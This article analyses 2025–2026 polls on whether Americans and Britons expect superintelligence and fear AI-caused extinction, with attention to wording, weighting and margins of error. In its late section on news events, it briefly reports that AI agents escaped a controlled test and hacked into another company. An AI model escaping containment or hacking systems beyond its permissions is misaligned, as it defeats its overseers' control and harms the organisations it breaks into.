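# Public opinion on superintelligence: who doubts it, who fears it, and who shapes those views

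## What do surveys mean by superintelligence, and what are people doubting or fearing?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science, strategy and programming. Meta and OpenAI have said that they intend to build it. Others want governments to forbid it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Pollsters have begun to ask the public about superintelligence, most often in America, and their results can look contradictory, partly because respondents, pollsters and politicians do not all use the word for the same thing.

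Most people know AI first-hand through today's systems, such as film recommendations, machine translation and chatbots like ChatGPT. Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people at all kinds of mental work, and superintelligence would surpass them. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* uses the same three levels but calls the lowest "single-task systems". That label no longer fits well, since one chatbot can now translate a letter, debug a program and explain a blood test.

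### The definitions that respondents read

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey that described the AI it was asking about in unusual detail. For its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey avoided the word "superintelligence" and described two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled professionals in many kinds of work, such as running a whole research project or diagnosing patients at a specialist's level. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included discoveries far beyond human researchers, plans that outmanoeuvre human organisations,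 and machines that improve themselves and design better successors.

Besides giving respondents a definition, Bryson Gillette told them that many AI researchers think the step from Expert-level to Superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. People who had never thought about the subject therefore read a short case for urgency before answering the questions.

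A year later the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, defines superintelligence as AI that would outsmart people in almost every area, and gives scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. This definition is similar to the 2025 one but less demanding. A machine somewhat cleverer than a typical adult at nearly everything would fit it, while the earlier description required a machine well ahead of the best people alive. The examples now include persuasion but not self-improvement. The populations also differ, because many adults are not registered to vote. A gap of a few points between the two polls would therefore be weak evidence that Americans had changed their minds.

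### Arrival, danger and action

A headline that people "worry about superintelligence" can reflect a belief that superintelligence will arrive, that it would be dangerous, or that it calls for action now. People often hold these beliefs together, but none of them implies the others.

Common Dreams collected reactions in late 2026 after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity could lose control of it. Wang believes that superintelligence is coming and is dangerous, but he was vaguer about what to do. He urged the industry to depart from its "default path", and Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that government should step in. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Enthusiasts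 also expect superintelligence to arrive, and look forward to cures for disease and an end to scarcity. Some say the United States must get there before China, which is also a call for action, but in the opposite direction from Ansari's.

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, said, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thought the risk from AI came from the "technofascists" who control the software. She would count as a doubter in a poll on whether superintelligence will be built, but might well count as alarmed in one on whether AI endangers society.

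A person can consistently believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone and that nobody will manage to build one, and so not worry about it. People can also support action without being confident that superintelligence will arrive. Sanders argued that if some leading scientists worry about AI escaping human control, with potentially catastrophic results, then society should do everything in its power to prevent it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is quite unlikely can accept this precautionary argument.

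People can also want regulation for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026, covered AI in general, including its effect on jobs, household bills, medicine and the arts. 65% of respondents said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% even of the few who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country over the next ten years. Respondents weren't asked about superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to count all these people as afraid of it.

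The 2025 Bryson Gillette survey did put separate questions on arrival, harm and whether to build, which makes it more useful than most. It also shows how easily the beliefs creep back together inside a single answer:

- On arrival, the firm's summary has one "prevent" group for Superhuman AI. That group combines people who think the technology will fall short with people who think government will stop it. Only the technological pessimists doubt that superintelligence is possible.
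- On danger, respondents judged how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". A person who trusts that the safeguards will be there can call harm very likely and feel fairly calm.
- Respondents also rated the potential extinction of humanity as a reason not to develop Superhuman AI. It is possible to call that an excellent reason while thinking extinction most improbable.
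- On action, the firm described as "not bought in" both those who would never allow Superhuman AI and those who would allow it once someone had shown that it was safe and controllable.

About 67% of adults thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 64% did not want it built on current terms. These shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of adults held both views. A poll with only one question about "support" would not have shown this overlap.

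The word "sceptic" is also ambiguous. It may describe someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive, someone who doubts that it would do harm, or someone who distrusts the companies. Bryson Gillette credited the respondents who knew most about current AI with a "healthy skepticism of advanced AI". They were sceptical of the project, but 77% of them expected Superhuman AI to be developed, compared with 54% of those who knew least. In the headline of eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), the word has another sense, since the article is about a backlash against AI and the data centres that run it. People who are sceptical in that sense may find superintelligence entirely plausible.

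### The White House renames AI

Since autumn 2026, the term "superintelligence" has had two meanings in American public life. In the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The instruction covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but not laws or existing regulations and contracts.

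Trump justified the new name by saying that current systems have outgrown the old one. But Section 3 of the order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, sets no higher standard of capability. For now, it gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. According to Business Today, that is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. The term therefore also covers software that recommends films.

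A narrower meaning may follow. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress could adopt it.

The new name conflicts with the older usage. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told the news agency AFP that "super intelligence" implies surpassing human intelligence, not just imitating it (reported in HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență”*). Trump seems to have meant something simpler. He had told the United Nations that the new name sounded much better and that "artificial" made the intelligence seem fake.

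Poll answers about super intelligence are hard to interpret when respondents understand the term differently. If a pollster asks, without defining it, whether companies should build super intelligence, one respondent may picture a machine beyond all human experts, while another who has picked up the government's usage pictures ChatGPT and a data centre down the road. Answers about timing are even harder to interpret. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey offered "already exists" as an answer, and a repeat that used the new term would draw that answer both from people who think today's models are superhuman and from people who have merely adopted the official vocabulary. There may also be a partisan effect, since Trump has tied the phrase closely to himself and some respondents will be reacting to him. Arnold & Porter note that he posted on 8 October that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial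 Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. The most suggestive evidence comes from a Census Bureau survey that now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term replaces artificial intelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 13.9% of firms answered "do not know" between 19 October and 1 November, up from 9.6% in the previous round. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share answering "yes" hardly changed. Confusion over the name would produce this pattern, but the data files do not show when the new wording began, and nobody has established that it caused the change.

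Other signs suggest that the public has mostly ignored the new name. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports that in late November Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, looked at a month of Google searches and found that people in all fifty states searched more for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence". The government's own website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, also still uses "AI" in its links to "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge".

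The ambiguity is therefore a reason to read later polls carefully, but not to discard them. The 2025 survey predates the order by a year. Bryson Gillette conducted its 2026 survey at the end of September, right around the signing, but gave respondents a definition. The ambiguity is most likely to affect answers in polls taken since the signing that used "superintelligence" without defining it.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

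Each survey's answers come from one or two thousand people, and how the pollster found them matters a good deal. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a known population, often using a list of home addresses, so that each member has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers who have signed up to take online surveys. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to volunteer, and those who do may well be more comfortable with technology than other people, which could skew their answers about AI.

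Both kinds of sample contain too many people from some groups and too few from others, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose that people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample. The pollster counts each of their answers 1.2 times and each graduate's answer 0.8 times, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of adults. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured, so it can't correct for a surplus of gadget lovers if the survey didn't ask about gadgets.

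The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. At the usual 95% confidence level, if a pollster could repeat the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

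Pollsters normally quote the margin of error for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. The Annenberg survey had 1,330 respondents from a probability-based panel, so the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,330), or about ±2.7 percentage points.

Annenberg reports a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points, which is more accurate here than the ±2.7 that would apply to a simple random sample of the same size. Its researchers weighted the sample by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. Weighting counts some answers more than others, so the result depends more on fewer people and is less precise. The design effect measures this loss as the variance of the actual estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have had. For this survey it was 1.68. The margin depends on the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √1.68, or about 1.3, from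 2.7 to 3.5. Annenberg's 1,330 interviews therefore gave about the same precision as 790 from a simple random sample. With this margin, the 65% who wanted more regulation could represent anywhere from about 61% to 69% of adults.

The margin of error is much wider for small groups. Only 84 respondents expected AI's impact to be very positive, and 43% of them still thought there was too little regulation. If the same design effect applies to this group, its margin is about ±14 points, so the true share could be as low as 29% or as high as 57%. Some optimists do want more regulation, but the sample is too small to tell whether most do.

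The 2025 Bryson Gillette survey states a margin of error of ±2.2 points, which is what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people without adjusting for weighting, although the firm did weight its data. A design effect like Annenberg's would make it ±2.8. Recruitment is a bigger worry, because Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel and describes them all as randomly selected, but doesn't explain how the panel found its members. If they volunteered, the margin covers only chance variation among the kind of people who join panels, and doesn't include any difference between their views and everyone else's.

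## How many people doubt that superintelligence will be built?

About a quarter of Americans think AI is unlikely ever to overtake human intelligence. YouGov's *AI* (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Of the respondents, 27% answered "not very likely" or "not likely at all", and 44% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. Another 10% thought AI was already more intelligent, and 19% were not sure. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and the margin of error, adjusted for weighting, is ±3.8 points.

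The question probably undercounts people who doubt that superintelligence in the strict sense will be built. Someone who expects a machine only slightly smarter than most people counts as a believer, even if they don't expect it until the year 2400, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

Doubt was a little more common among Republicans (32%) than Democrats (23%), though with only three or four hundred people in each group, chance could explain much of the gap. Adults under 30 were also more doubtful (32%) than those aged 45 to 64 (22%). College graduates and people without a degree were almost equally doubtful, but graduates were less likely to say they weren't sure.

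### Has doubt grown or shrunk?

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that opinion data on AI that can be compared over many years are rare. One exception is a question that YouGov put to just over 1,000 American adults twice a year, in eleven waves from January 2021 to December 2025. Respondents choose whether most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans, will be able to do so in future, or will never be able to, according to Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026). TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports that in the British version of October 2023, 50% thought robots would be able to and 19% thought they would not.

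The word "robots" makes this series hard to apply to superintelligence, since some respondents will think of vacuum cleaners or factory arms. The question about AI is closer to the subject, and YouGov had also asked it of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023. More than 60% thought that AI would probably become more intelligent than people or already had, and fewer than a quarter thought it unlikely. In 2026, 54% thought it would probably happen or already had. The two surveys aren't perfectly comparable, because one covered all adults and the other only citizens, but they don't suggest that Americans became more certain that AI would overtake them as it improved over those three years.

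### When people expect it

Far fewer people seem to doubt superintelligence when a pollster describes it and asks when it will be developed. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette found that very few thought superhuman AI would never be developed. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years and that the same share expected expert-level AI within two. Both figures may include people who chose "already exists".

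When asked separately how development would go, 23% of respondents expected something to prevent superhuman AI and 11% were unsure. Only 15% expected something to prevent expert-level AI. Some of the 23% expected the government to step in, so the share who doubted that the technology could be built must be smaller.

People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were more likely to think that superhuman AI would be prevented than people who did well on a test of that knowledge. Of those who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 36% thought so, compared with 15% of those who scored highest on the firm's test of what current AI can do.

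Most respondents did not think it very likely that expert-level AI would quickly turn into superhuman AI, even though the survey's introduction had suggested that it might. Bryson Gillette asked them to rate the likelihood from 0 to 100. Roughly a third of all adults rated a quick transition very likely, including about 42% of the high scorers, 31% of the middle group and 20% of the low scorers. The firm's summary calls this "few", which seems a little strong. About half of adults expected expert-level AI by 2027 and about half expected superhuman AI by 2030, a gap of about three years that is consistent with these ratings.

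Americans expected human-level AI fairly soon even before ChatGPT. *High-level machine intelligence*, a report from January 2019, found that the public saw a 54% chance of a machine being built within ten years that was better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Such a machine would be well short of superintelligence. The 54% is also a probability, not a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the Future of Life Institute's 49%.

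British expectations of human-level AI changed little in the first year of the chatbot boom. Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the public think about AI?* that 47% of British adults expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 49% a year earlier. A fifth thought it had already arrived. Half thought no AI could equal human intelligence without having emotions. Some people who doubt that AI will match human intelligence may therefore be doubting that it will have feelings, which the usual definition of superintelligence doesn't require.

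### Will AI outperform professionals in ten years?

YouGov's 2026 survey also asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at specific kinds of work, both now and a decade from now. The table combines "somewhat better" and "much better" answers, then shows "much better" separately.

| Task | AI better now | AI better in ten years | AI much better in ten years | Not sure about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
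| Translating languages | 47% | 45% | 21% | 16% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Predicting the weather | 33% | 40% | 14% | 21% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% | 9% | 20% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% | 10% | 16% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% | 4% | 22% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% | 4% | 19% |

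The figures for research and software hardly change over the decade. If the answers are taken at face value, most people judge the AI of 2036 by what AI can do in 2026, and expect it to be good at the same things. Scientific research is a useful test of whether people expect superintelligence, which, as usually defined, would far surpass the best scientists. Only 9% of respondents expected AI to be much better than professional researchers by 2036, which is a lower standard than surpassing the best ones.

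Some Americans expect AI to improve relative to professional researchers. While 39% rated it worse than researchers now, 33% expected it to be worse in ten years. The share who answered "better" can understate expected progress, because it would leave out anyone who thinks AI will go from much worse than a scientist to only somewhat worse.

The sample is also too small to detect small changes on a single task. Each person saw a random 15 of the 22 tasks, so only about 750 people answered about each one. Random selection doesn't bias the result, but having fewer answers widens the margin of error to about ±4 points for a figure near 27%. The margin on the difference between two such figures could be as wide as ±6 points, so the two-point rise for research might reflect no real change or a rise of several points. YouGov does not say whether people saw the same 15 tasks both times, so it's impossible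 to tell from the totals how many individuals expected AI to improve at a given task. But the "better" share rose for 21 of the 22 tasks, and the average change across all 22 was a rise of four points, so people probably do expect a small improvement.

A fifth of the people asked whether AI will outperform researchers in ten years weren't sure, and 28% expected that it will. If all of the unsure people leaned towards AI, that share would rise to 48%. They are unlikely to all lean that way, but it would be just as wrong to count them all as doubters.

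Expectations for the next decade were higher three years earlier. When YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens in June 2023, 55% thought that AI would be better than professional translators in ten years, and 43% thought the same of software. By 2026 these figures had dropped to 45% and 37%. The share expecting AI to be better at forecasting the weather also fell, from 46% to 40%. The drop is more surprising because the later respondents were looking three years further ahead. YouGov had also shortened its list of tasks from 30 to 22, but that alone seems unlikely to have lowered the numbers so consistently. Perhaps people had used chatbots by then and seen them make mistakes, but the polls did not test this.

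These answers are very hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's. In one poll, half of adults expected AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually everything within five years. In the other, taken six months later, just over a quarter expected AI to be even somewhat better than professional scientists within ten. Anyone who believes the first claim should also believe the second, so the second figure should be larger. Instead it is 21 points smaller, a gap that sampling error can't explain.

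The most likely explanation is how the pollsters asked the question. The institute's respondents had read that named companies were working on superhuman AI, and then chose a date from eight options, including "never". YouGov's respondents had no such introduction and had to picture a machine doing a particular job. Many people may find "superhuman AI by 2030" plausible as a general idea but not believe that a computer will run a laboratory. If so, they don't have a settled forecast, and neither poll should be quoted as showing when the public expects superintelligence.

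Other polls also find doubts about particular abilities. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at answering factual questions, while 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. People who used AI a lot rated it more highly on all three. In a YouGov survey that June, 29% of workers thought AI could do most other people's jobs as well as those people do, while 56% thought it could not, and 23% thought it could do their own. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people, but not better.

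### Are the doubters less afraid?

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have less reason to fear it, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do fear it less. YouGov asked the same 1,099 people about AI overtaking human intelligence and about AI ending the human race, but didn't publish a cross-tabulation of the answers. In total, 54% thought that AI would probably overtake human intelligence or already had, and 45% were concerned about it ending the human race. These totals don't show whether the doubters were less concerned. Since they add up to 99%, the two groups might not overlap, though they almost certainly do.

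Bryson Gillette's knowledge test is the nearest substitute. Low scorers were less likely than high scorers to expect superhuman AI, and they also worried less about the dangers of AI. Among low scorers, 48% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers. And 30% of low scorers thought advanced AI would very probably cause significant harm if companies built it without proper safeguards, compared with 67% of high scorers.

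Part of this difference could come from low scorers choosing "not sure" more often, which lowers the share choosing every other answer. But even among people who gave a forecast, about 84% of high scorers expected superhuman AI, compared with 64% of low scorers. The self-described experts fit the pattern too. They were unusually likely to think superhuman AI would be prevented, and 46% supported unrestricted development, making them one of the most permissive groups in the survey.

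Comparing groups can still mislead. Knowing what AI can do might make people both more confident that it will advance and more worried about where it leads, without either belief affecting the other. Within each knowledge group, the people who doubted that superintelligence would arrive might even have been more frightened than those who expected it. To find out, a pollster would have to compare each person's answers to the two questions.

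### Do people know that companies are trying to build it?

Some people may doubt that superintelligence will be built because they don't know that anyone is trying. In a 2024 survey, Dupont and colleagues found that 40% of British adults were unaware that leading AI laboratories aimed to build it. That figure is now dated. The fieldwork took place before Britain's 2024 general election campaign, at a time when only 15% of adults regularly used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and company leaders have talked about superintelligence a great deal since then.

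No pollster appears to have published a newer version of the question. The nearest American figure comes from Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Only 5% said they were unfamiliar with the topic of "AI dominating humans", but people could know the topic from the *Terminator* films without knowing that it bears on real companies' plans. The Future of Life Institute's survey can't show how many people knew of those plans either, because its respondents read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI before they answered any questions about it.

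## How many people fear superintelligence, and why do polls give different numbers?

Depending on the poll, between 27% and 73% of Americans in 2026 feared that AI could wipe out humanity. The lowest figure comes from an early-summer poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

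Other polls fall in between. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by the London firm Public First for Politico that asked how great the risk was. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC News' account of its poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the related but milder worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. The table also includes the spring 2026 YouGov survey that asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence.

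| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Concern about AI ending the human race | 45% concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
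| CBS News/YouGov | 16 to 18 September | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults, probability sample | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

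These questions are about AI in general, not superintelligence specifically. An AI that could end the human race would presumably be far more capable than today's, so the answers are the closest thing to a measure of how many people fear superintelligence. But some respondents may have imagined a less capable AI that had gained control of nuclear weapons.

### Where the pollster draws the line

Much of the difference between polls comes from which answers their headline figures include. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives Politico's total as 63%, which several news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". That total includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk, and without them it falls to 37%. ABC's 33% counts only people who saw a high risk. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the "very concerned", who make up 38%, with the "somewhat concerned".

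These three autumn polls have headline figures of 33%, 63% and 73%, but counting only the strongest answers gives 33%, 37% and 38%. The match may be partly luck, since someone can be very concerned about a risk without thinking it is high. Still, it suggests that roughly a third of adults were strongly worried about extinction that autumn. Another quarter to a third had a milder worry, which a pollster could either count or leave out.

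The answer options also mean different things to different people, because none of these polls attached numbers to them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. A respondent who thinks the chance is 15% could reasonably tell Politico's pollster that the risk is significant, Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

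### Concern, likelihood and deadlines

Polls that ask how "concerned" people are about extinction are hard to interpret. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, objected that people could read the question in several ways. Their answers might reflect how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these. A parent can be very concerned about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens.

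Quinnipiac's question has the same ambiguity and a lower threshold for concern. It asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, so even someone confident that humanity would survive could be concerned.

Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and asked about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. These last two figures are much lower than YouGov's 46%, but the difference between concern and likelihood may not explain the gap.

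Whether a poll asks about likelihood or concern doesn't explain much of the gap, though. In a second poll that same April, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about both. It found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, almost the same as the 46% who were concerned about it. The answers did differ for some other causes of extinction. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers would welcome it.

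Two other differences may better explain Rethink Priorities' low figures. One is that YouGov's question about AI had no deadline, so a respondent could answer "likely" while thinking of something centuries away. When YouGov did set deadlines, in asking about human extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand.

The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer but did not count it in its totals. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% might well have picked "slightly likely" there and "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll, where that answer counted towards the 44%.

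Rethink Priorities also considered whether people were hiding their real views for fear of sounding unhinged or naive. It asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, because people may be more candid about other people's beliefs than about their own. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, compared with the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own fears, or they may equally have overestimated other people's.

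### Opinions formed during the survey

Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown (acquiescence bias). This may have raised the result of a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* adds that 22% disagreed, and that Ipsos surveyed more than 4,440 adults between 9 and 15 May. A month earlier, YouGov had found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race.

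Acquiescence probably isn't the only reason for that 15-point gap. A threat to civilisation is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, so people might accept it more readily however the question is asked. To isolate the effect of acquiescence, a pollster would have to split a sample at random and present the same claim to one half as a statement and to the other as a choice between opposites.

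A later poll gives a clearer sign of the habit. Android Central (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, conducted for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025. In it, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better but would "never surpass human intelligence". Five months later, when YouGov asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, only 27% thought it unlikely. Many respondents probably accepted the October statement because it sounded reasonable, and some were probably agreeing mainly with its first half. So many Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds over one winter. A forced choice, in which people must pick between stated alternatives, would have made them decide whether AI will surpass human intelligence.

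Naming a specific danger can also raise concern. Early in its second 2023 poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same interview, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it and 46% about AI causing it.

These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity has a reason to be concerned about humanity ending. YouGov compares the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than the plain event it contains. A mushroom cloud is easier to picture than "the end of the human race". Decades of films may have made a rogue machine easy to picture too, so any question that names AI may produce some of the fear it measures.

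Answers that people form on the spot should also change when a pollster asks again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 American adults twice in 2026, first in February or March and then in June or July. The correlation between each person's two answers about AI's likely impact on the country over ten years was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 would mean no relationship. Views were therefore fairly stable, but many people changed their answers. Answers about human extinction may well be less stable, because it is a less familiar subject than AI's overall impact.

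The answers can still be informative. YouGov designed its second 2023 poll partly to find out whether its first had frightened people. In the first, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and then mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. In the second, it dropped the question about overtaking, moved the mention of profound risks to later in the survey, and asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Ten percent did, and YouGov asked only the rest how concerned they were.

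After all these changes, the total who were concerned was still 46%. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, and in the second, 18% and 28%. The effects of the changes could have cancelled out, but the simplest interpretation is that the total did not depend on the lead-up to the question. A national total can hold steady even when individuals change their answers, provided that about as many people become more concerned as become less concerned.

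### Samples and sponsors

Differences between samples probably matter less than differences in wording. The Argument surveyed registered voters, while the others surveyed all adults or all citizens. ABC used a probability sample, and YouGov used an opt-in panel.

YouGov's second 2023 poll gives a rough idea of how much having too many technology enthusiasts in such a panel could distort the result. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If an opt-in panel had ten too many frequent users and ten too few non-users in every hundred respondents, it would overstate total concern by 10% of the 26-point difference, or 2.6 points. An error of that size can't explain the 40-point gap between Quinnipiac and ABC.

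A sponsor that wants a particular answer could have a larger influence through its choice of wording. News organisations, a university and YouGov itself ran the polls in the table. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they don't campaign for limits on AI, though alarming results make better headlines. Sponsors also don't always get the answers one might expect. Rethink Priorities hoped its poll would help people who advocate reducing AI risks, but it reported far less fear of extinction than YouGov had.

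A question's context may matter more than who paid for the poll. ABC asked about extinction as one of several risks, and the fewest adults rated it a high risk. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Extinction may have seemed remote next to hacking and layoffs, and respondents may have kept "high risk" for things they could already see happening.

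### Has fear of extinction grown?

Some of the 2026 polls were also taken before a run of frightening news, and others after it. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that week, after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. On 12 September, the day before Politico began polling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together.

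Changes in public fear over time probably don't explain the gaps between the headline figures. The Argument's 27% came before these events, Quinnipiac's 73% came after them, and ABC's 33% came later still. If all three polls measured the same opinion, fear would have almost tripled over the summer and then fallen by more than half within a few weeks. Between the last two polls, President Trump called the warnings a hoax and met technology executives at the White House, but this is unlikely to have reassured people enough to cause such a large drop.

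It is better to follow one question over time. On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov they were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about AI ending the human race. By 20 November, the share was 43% of 1,989 adults, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Nanji reports in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* that it had fallen further, to 36% of 1,110 adults polled between 27 November and 3 December 2024.

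Chance could explain the first fall of three points, but not the full ten-point decline, because the margin of error on the difference is about ±4 points even with a generous allowance for weighting. Americans therefore seem to have become less concerned about extinction over those twenty months, while AI was improving fast. YouGov ran its first poll shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and concern may have fallen as the news coverage died down.

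By mid-September 2026, concern had returned, at least among some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The comparison gives no total for all adults, but we can narrow it down with some arithmetic.

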